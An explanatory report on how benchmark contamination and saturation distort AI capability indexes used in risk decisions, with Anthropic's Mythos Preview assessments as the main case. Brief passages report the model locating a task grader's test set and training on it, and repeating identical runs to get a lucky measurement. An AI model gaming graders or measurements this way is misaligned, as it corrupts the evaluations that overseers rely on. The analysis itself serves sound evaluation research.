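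According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the QA-base collection in Soofi S's training data was supposed to contain only reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. But GPQA has no separate practice set, and its files on Hugging Face are labeled "train" by default. The consortium's software relied on such labels, so it also included reworded GPQA test questions, some of them from GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German. Outsiders found the mistake in the published data.

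The most useful comparison is with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data. The last column gives the difference between the two models after dividing by the best score in the consortium's tables:

| Part of the index | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Best score | Soofi S's lead (normalized points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 72.0 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 3.0 |
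| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 19.2 |
| English average | 70.1 | 68.3 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| German average | 79.1 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 5.1 |

The average lead is 5.9 points, and GPQA Diamond contributes 66% of it, or 68% if the programming part also includes German-language problems. Without GPQA, the average lead on the other four parts is 2.5 points. GPQA's share is large partly because of how the index scales scores. The best GPQA score was 50%, so each point on GPQA counted as two, while each point on GSM8K counted as about 1.2. GPQA's share is smaller in other comparisons, such as 37% of the lead over the American model Olmo 3 32B.

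These shares show how much of each lead depended on a contaminated benchmark, but not how much was inflation, because Soofi S might have outscored Nemotron on GPQA without the leak. If the leak explains the whole 9.6-point difference, the memorized share is about 15%, or about 19 of the 198 questions. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent scores of this size is about 9.5 points.

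Before the discovery, Droste and colleagues attributed the GPQA gain mainly to the late stage of training, which focused on reasoning. The training record contained no sign of another cause. Soofi S's GPQA score had risen gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, much like its scores on clean benchmarks.

The consortium then dropped GPQA and recalculated the results. The Decoder reports that the models' order did not change, and that a member of the consortium confirmed the overall results with test data it had withheld. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but a risk regression also uses the distances between models, and removing GPQA cuts Soofi S's lead over Nemotron by more than half.

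The choice of programming tests also affects which model ranks higher. Soofi S beats Nemotron on the two older English-language tests in the table's programming average. But it scores 31.0% to Nemotron's 38.1% on LBPP, a test designed with contamination in mind, which the consortium reported separately. Including LBPP in the average would put Nemotron ahead on programming. But LBPP is also much harder, so the reversal doesn't prove that leaked answers raised the other scores.

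### How item response theory combines scores

More elaborate indexes estimate how hard each benchmark is at the same time as they estimate how capable each model is. Psychologists developed this approach, called item response theory, to score exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar method to AI, and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a standard two-parameter version, which Epoch AI has also used for a mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the expected score satisfies

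log-odds of score = α(θ − d)

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to connect the results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*.

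If α is 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score rises to 73% when capability is one unit above the difficulty, 95% at three units, and 98% at four. A strong model's score on an easy benchmark therefore gives little information about how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. The model's estimated capability depends mainly on the few benchmarks that are still hard for it.

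The effect of contamination on such an index depends on which models have seen the answers. If every model's log-odds on a benchmark rise by the same amount, the fit lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leaves the capability estimates unchanged. But if older models finished training before the benchmark appeared, only newer models gain from a leak, which can inflate their capability estimates.

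### Anthropic's index and its risk decision

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview against a threshold in its safety policy for automated AI research. Part of the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic used the AECI, its own version of the ECI, to help judge whether AI was speeding up its research.

The AECI combines results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models or evaluations appear in both Epoch AI's data and Anthropic's, so the two are weakly linked. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars.

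To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models against time, leaving out models that did not improve on their predecessors, and fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. The slope ratio, which is the later slope divided by the earlier one, was between 1.86 and 4.3 for breakpoints at the three preceding models. That range includes 2, so the measurement could not show whether the rate of progress had doubled, let alone whether AI was the cause.

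A slope ratio is sensitive to errors in the newest score. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes later figures from Anthropic, in which the earlier trend was about 13.6 AECI points a year and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of progress. At the earlier rate, scores would rise 2.3 points in two months. If the later line covered only two months, a one-point error in the newest model's score would change the ratio by about 0.44.

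Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much a score depends on which benchmarks are in the sample, but it can't reveal an error that many of them share. Suppose an index has 20 equally informative benchmarks with α = 1, and leaked answers raise a new model's log-odds by 0.7 on ten of them. The model's estimated capability will be 0.35 too high. Each refit will use 16 benchmarks, of which six to ten are contaminated, so its error will be between 0.26 and 0.44. The error bars will be narrow even though every refit overestimates the model's capability. If all 20 benchmarks are contaminated to the same degree, the error will be 0.7 every time.

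Reworded test items in training data, which the usual filters miss, could cause a shared error of this kind. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning and found equivalents of 78% of the Codeforces problems they checked. Benchmark-targeted training could also raise many scores at once. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks and models influence each other's development. An apparent acceleration in 2024, in both the ECI and the length of tasks models can complete, may therefore be partly a measurement artefact.

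Anthropic's index has some protection against this because internal benchmarks are much less likely than public ones to be in the training data. A model can still exploit an internal benchmark during a test, though. In one of Anthropic's forecasting tasks, Mythos Preview found the grader's test set and trained on it, and Anthropic excluded the results it had flagged as invalid.

Anthropic also repeated the analysis without particular families of benchmarks, which should expose an error confined to one family. It then refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This is a better check than resampling for errors that typically affect new models, but it would still miss a new kind of leak that first affected Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks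 its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

Taking the highest-scoring configuration of each model, as Anthropic did, could also overstate capability, especially for Mythos Preview, whose estimates were unusually noisy.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, for reasons that did not depend on the index:

- Interviews with staff attributed the identifiable advances to human researchers.
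- The trend up to Mythos Preview reflected help from earlier models, so it could not show how much Mythos Preview would speed up later work.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power.
- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own turned out to be exaggerated.

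The main reason for the decision was a judgement from daily use that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers, so an inflated AECI score probably would not have changed the result. Still, Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than in those about earlier models. The public can't check the interview evidence because the details of the advances are confidential, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more information.

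### Later models

Results for later models make a simple error in the April score less likely. According to the figures in the LessWrong comment, Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend. If recent leaks had inflated the scores of all new models by a similar amount, Opus 4.7 should have been further above that trend. But the leaks may have inflated only Mythos Preview's score, or the old trend may already have included a steady increase in contamination.

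In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model's research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 and still below the threshold. The index had a larger role in the next release. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those models, reports that their AECI score was on the trend that began with Mythos Preview. If an isolated error had produced the April result, later scores should have dropped back towards the old trend, but an error that affected all the newer models would have kept them on the new one.

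According to the commentary, Anthropic now uses the AECI as a proxy for whether a model is much more advanced than the last, and uses that to judge both whether the previous model sped up research and whether the new one will. Anthropic therefore relies more heavily on the index at the level where it has the fewest suitable benchmarks. Inflated scores could make ordinary progress look like acceleration, and a shortage of hard benchmarks could hide a real jump in capability.

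Narrower indexes measure a particular danger more directly but average fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index of hacking ability and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting software flaws. If all fifteen had equal weight and α = 1, a leak that raised the log-odds on one of them by 0.7 would raise the index by about 0.05, which is a small error but larger than the 0.007 it would cause in an index of 100 benchmarks. Most of the fifteen measure the ability to build exploits, so benchmark-targeted training on that skill could raise many of the scores together.

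## Judging one ceiling score and entering it in a risk model

A researcher can enter a ceiling score in a risk model as a single number, a lower bound or a range. The best choice depends on what produced the score. Capability, memorization, broken items and benchmark-targeted training predict different test results:

| Explanation | Parallel test set | Post-cutoff items | Memorization filter | Clean ceiling |
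|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score stays about the same | Score stays about the same | Flags few items; score hardly changes without them | Score is at or below it |
| Memorization | Score falls | Score falls | Flags many items; score falls without them | Score may exceed it |
| Broken items that reject correct work | Score rises if the new items are sound | Score stays the same if the new items have the same faults | Makes little difference | Top scores bunch just below it |
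| Benchmark-targeted training | Score holds up in the same format but falls in a new one | Same as for a parallel set | Flags few items | Score is usually at or below it |

Checking the items and transcripts first makes sense because a grading fault or a looked-up answer can distort every other test. AI agents have made this less work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases with the faults its agents had identified. The next step is to test the model on new items, along with an older model whose training ended before the benchmark appeared, so that a change in difficulty affects both. The memorization filter comes last because its error rates are the least certain.

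Some patterns fit more than one cause. If a score holds up on new items and the filter flags little, the model may be capable, or its developer may have trained it for that kind of test. Changing the answer format can help separate the two, as it did on MMLU. If the score falls on new items but the filter finds nothing, the model may have remembered the idea behind a solution but not its wording, the new items may be harder, or the old tests may have accepted faulty work. A score above the clean ceiling could come from recall, looked-up answers or good guesses about hidden requirements.

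Official guidance covers much of this checking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to check whether a benchmark still separates the top models. It also recommends keeping questions or answers private, turning off internet access where a task doesn't need it, and using AI tools that people have checked to scan transcripts for cheating.

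The network also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of items and reporting results on another, and suggests putting 20% to 30% of the items in the second set as a starting point. For GPQA Diamond, that would mean reporting results on only 40 to 59 questions. A score of 94.5% on 50 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points, twice that of the full test.

However, the guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no rule for using a saturated or contaminated score. A January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards institute, does have a section on analyzing and reporting results, but the practices in the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, are preliminary and voluntary.

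### Entering a saturated score as a lower bound

When a model solves every item, its true ability is somewhere above the highest level the benchmark can measure. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same kind of result when a heavier person steps on it.

Claude Mythos Preview's result on Cybench is an example. Let p be its average success rate on tasks of this kind. If the 35 tasks are a random sample, the probability of solving all of them, with one attempt at each, is

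likelihood = p³⁵

This rises all the way to p = 1, so the result sets no upper limit. For a lower limit, we can find the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 0.05^(1/35) = 0.918

The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 92%, or 2.4 in log-odds.

Anthropic ran each task ten times. Counting all 350 successes separately would raise the bound to 99.1%, or 4.8 in log-odds, but only for those 35 tasks, because repeated attempts provide little information about how the model would do on other tasks. The 35 tasks weren't a random sample either, because Anthropic left out five of Cybench's 40 for technical reasons. If the model had failed all five, its score would have been 87.5%.

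Older models with ceiling scores can stay in the regression as censored observations. A researcher normally chooses the line that makes the recorded data most probable. A model with a measured capability x and a risk record y contributes f(y | x) · g(x) to that probability. For a model known only to be above a bound L, the contribution is

∫ f(y | x) · g(x) dx, taken from x = L to infinity

Here f(y | x) is the probability of the risk record for a model of capability x, given the line and the scatter around it, and g(x) is how common that level of capability is among the models. The integral covers every capability above L, and the model's risk record helps determine where in that range it lies. A fuller version replaces the sharp limit at L with the likelihood of the test result, such as p³⁵.

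A simpler method is to leave out the older models that reached the ceiling. In the invented example where a benchmark stopped at a capability of 3, treating the two top models' scores as exact raised the slope from 1.00 to 1.18. Leaving those two models out returns the slope to 1.00. But the remaining models have capabilities of only 0, 1 and 2, so the margin of error for a new model at 5 is about 2.8 times as wide as it would be with accurate scores for all five.

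A new model has no risk record, so its risk estimate depends on what the researcher assumes about capabilities above the bound. Suppose the true log-odds of harm are −6 + capability, and the model's capability is at least 2.4. Its risk is then at least 2.7%. If every capability from 2.4 to 5 is equally likely, the average risk is 11%. If the range extends to 8, the average is 37%. The benchmark can't show which range is better, because it contains no tasks at those levels.

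Treating ceiling scores as exact can also make unequal models look the same. Many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated. According to Epoch AI, this was one reason people missed how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Another was that some of the tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

### Entering a doubtful score as a range

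If a model may have memorized some answers, the researcher can work backwards from the observed score. Solving the inflation formula for the true success rate gives

p = (observed − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the memorized share. For an observed score of 95% and the same invented line, the results are:

| Memorized share | True success rate | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 4.5% |
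| 25% | 93.3% | 2.64 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 2.20 | 2.2% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.0% |

If m could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, the success rate is between 90% and 95% and the predicted risk is between 2.2% and 4.5%.

Near the ceiling, even good evidence sets only a loose upper limit on m. Suppose a model scores 94.5% on GPQA Diamond and also on 198 perfectly matched new questions. The 95% confidence interval still allows a true fall of 4.5 points, which corresponds to a memorized share, m, of 45%. A recall test such as Anthropic's on BrowseComp estimates the share of all answers that a model remembers, which equals m only if the model remembers the same share of the questions it would otherwise fail.

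Memorization also weakens a lower bound. If Mythos Preview recalled solutions to half of the Cybench tasks it would otherwise have failed, the bound on its unaided success rate would fall from 92% to 84% (1.6 in log-odds). The result would still have no upper bound.

The score also needs a range when some items are broken, unless the researcher can rescore the model on the sound items alone. When the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, OpenAI had found 82 of the 500 items to be flawed. The top-scoring model therefore solved between 77% of the sound items, if it passed every flawed one, and 97%, if it passed none. Those two rates are 2.2 apart in log-odds.

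The researcher must also allow for errors in the older models' scores. In the invented example where memorization raised the measured capabilities of the two strongest older models by 0.75, suppose the new model's measured capability is 5.75 but may also be 0.75 too high. Allowing for error only in the new model's score gives a risk of 11% to 17%, which excludes the true value of 27%. Allowing for the same error in the two older models' scores widens the range to 11% to 44%, which is much less precise but includes the true value.

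### Using new items or dropping the benchmark

Testing on new items can produce a single estimate instead of a range. Measuring a success rate of 90% to within 3 points takes about 380 items. At GSM1k's price of roughly $150 per problem, that would cost about $58,000, and expert-level questions would probably cost more. The researcher must also run the older models on the new items or have some other way to put both sets of scores on the same scale.

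New test items stay new only if someone keeps them secret. In July 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, announced a program that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment, partly to prevent contamination. Participation is voluntary (NIST, 2026), so the program can't guarantee clean scores for every model in a risk regression. Secrecy also doesn't prevent saturation. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes a long research task internal to Anthropic that the model nearly saturates.

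Dropping the benchmark takes no work, but it discards whatever real information the scores contain. If a capability index has four equally informative benchmarks at a model's level, removing one increases the standard error by about 15%. The loss is greater in a cyberattack model where Cybench is the only measure of cryptography skill. Researchers should decide in advance when to drop a benchmark, and drop it for every model, because otherwise it is easy to remove only the results that look inconvenient.

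Calculating a range is usually the best place to start because it needs no new data. If both ends of the range lead to the same decision, neither new items nor a better estimate of m would change it. Otherwise, new items are easier to justify.

### What Anthropic did with unusable benchmarks

Anthropic omitted MMMU-Pro from its April 2026 system card because it could not estimate how much contamination had affected the score. The omission mattered fairly little because the card still had four other tests involving images, but readers could no longer compare Mythos Preview with other models on MMMU-Pro. Publishing the score with a range would have allowed some comparison, although the range might have been very wide.

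Cybench's problem was saturation. Anthropic published the perfect score but said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models, and gave more weight to CyberGym and to attempts to find flaws in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that ask a model to reproduce a known software flaw from a general description. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a difference of 0.88 in log-odds, so CyberGym could still distinguish between them.

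Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, has no Cybench section. It includes ExploitBench instead, but thezvi considered that benchmark essentially saturated by November.

Anthropic entered a saturated score as "inconclusive" for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. A version of the model without safeguards had been tested on simulated people and had scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The simulation is a good reason for doubt, because a model that persuades simulated people may fail with real ones. Saturation is a weaker reason, because a saturated score still sets a lower bound on performance in the test, so it isn't evidence that the model is less capable than its score suggests.

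Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had a similar limitation. They were designed to rule out dangerous ability, because Anthropic reasoned that a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up research dramatically. Passing does not show that a model has those skills. Mythos Preview passed nearly all the tests. In one, it made a program run 399 times faster, beyond the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic did not use the test results to decide whether the model had reached the company's research threshold, and relied mainly on its experience of using the model.

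### The case for and against relying on judgement

Daily use covers work that benchmarks leave out. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding priorities and checking its own work. In one case, a user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model wrote, over 38 turns and in some cases after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimization, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. These failures happened on internal work with no published answers that could have been memorized. They are good evidence that high scores on well-defined tasks overstated the model's ability to replace a researcher.

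But Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the model's limitations, so they can't show how common such failures are. The officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy made the judgement, and the company acknowledged that the basis for it was hard to explain to outsiders. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after further discussion, but did not hold that discussion.

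METR (2026) questioned this kind of evidence in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, which cited an earlier staff survey. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence. Most readers therefore could not check that evidence.

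More access helps outside reviewers, but they still have to use judgement. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Some estimates in informal staff polls reached a twelvefold gain in working speed, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

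Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement as well. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the findings harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other developers move faster and so increase the risks.

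The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November shows how much can depend on judgement when a measurement is close to a threshold. On Anthropic's index, the pace of progress was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and the threshold was a doubling caused by AI. Anthropic concluded that its use of the model was not doubling the pace. thezvi thought the company could not say this with confidence, because 32 of the 100 refits of the index gave a ratio of 2 or more. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold had probably been crossed.

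However, these ratios include progress from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase and the contributions add up, a 1.88-fold pace would be 1.70-fold with AI's contribution alone, which is below the threshold. At the top of the interval, it would be 2.02-fold, just above the threshold. The index isn't enough to settle the question, because the answer also depends on a judgement about AI's share.

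The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened, which is a strong argument against waiting for staff to notice a change.

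Thezvi's more practical criticism is that Anthropic doesn't specify which results would change its mind. A developer could do this before testing a model by stating the probability it assigns to each capability level above the range its benchmarks can measure. Those probabilities would supply the g(x) needed for a censored observation. Outsiders could then see how much of the risk estimate came from the test and how much from the developer's opinion, and compare that opinion with later results.
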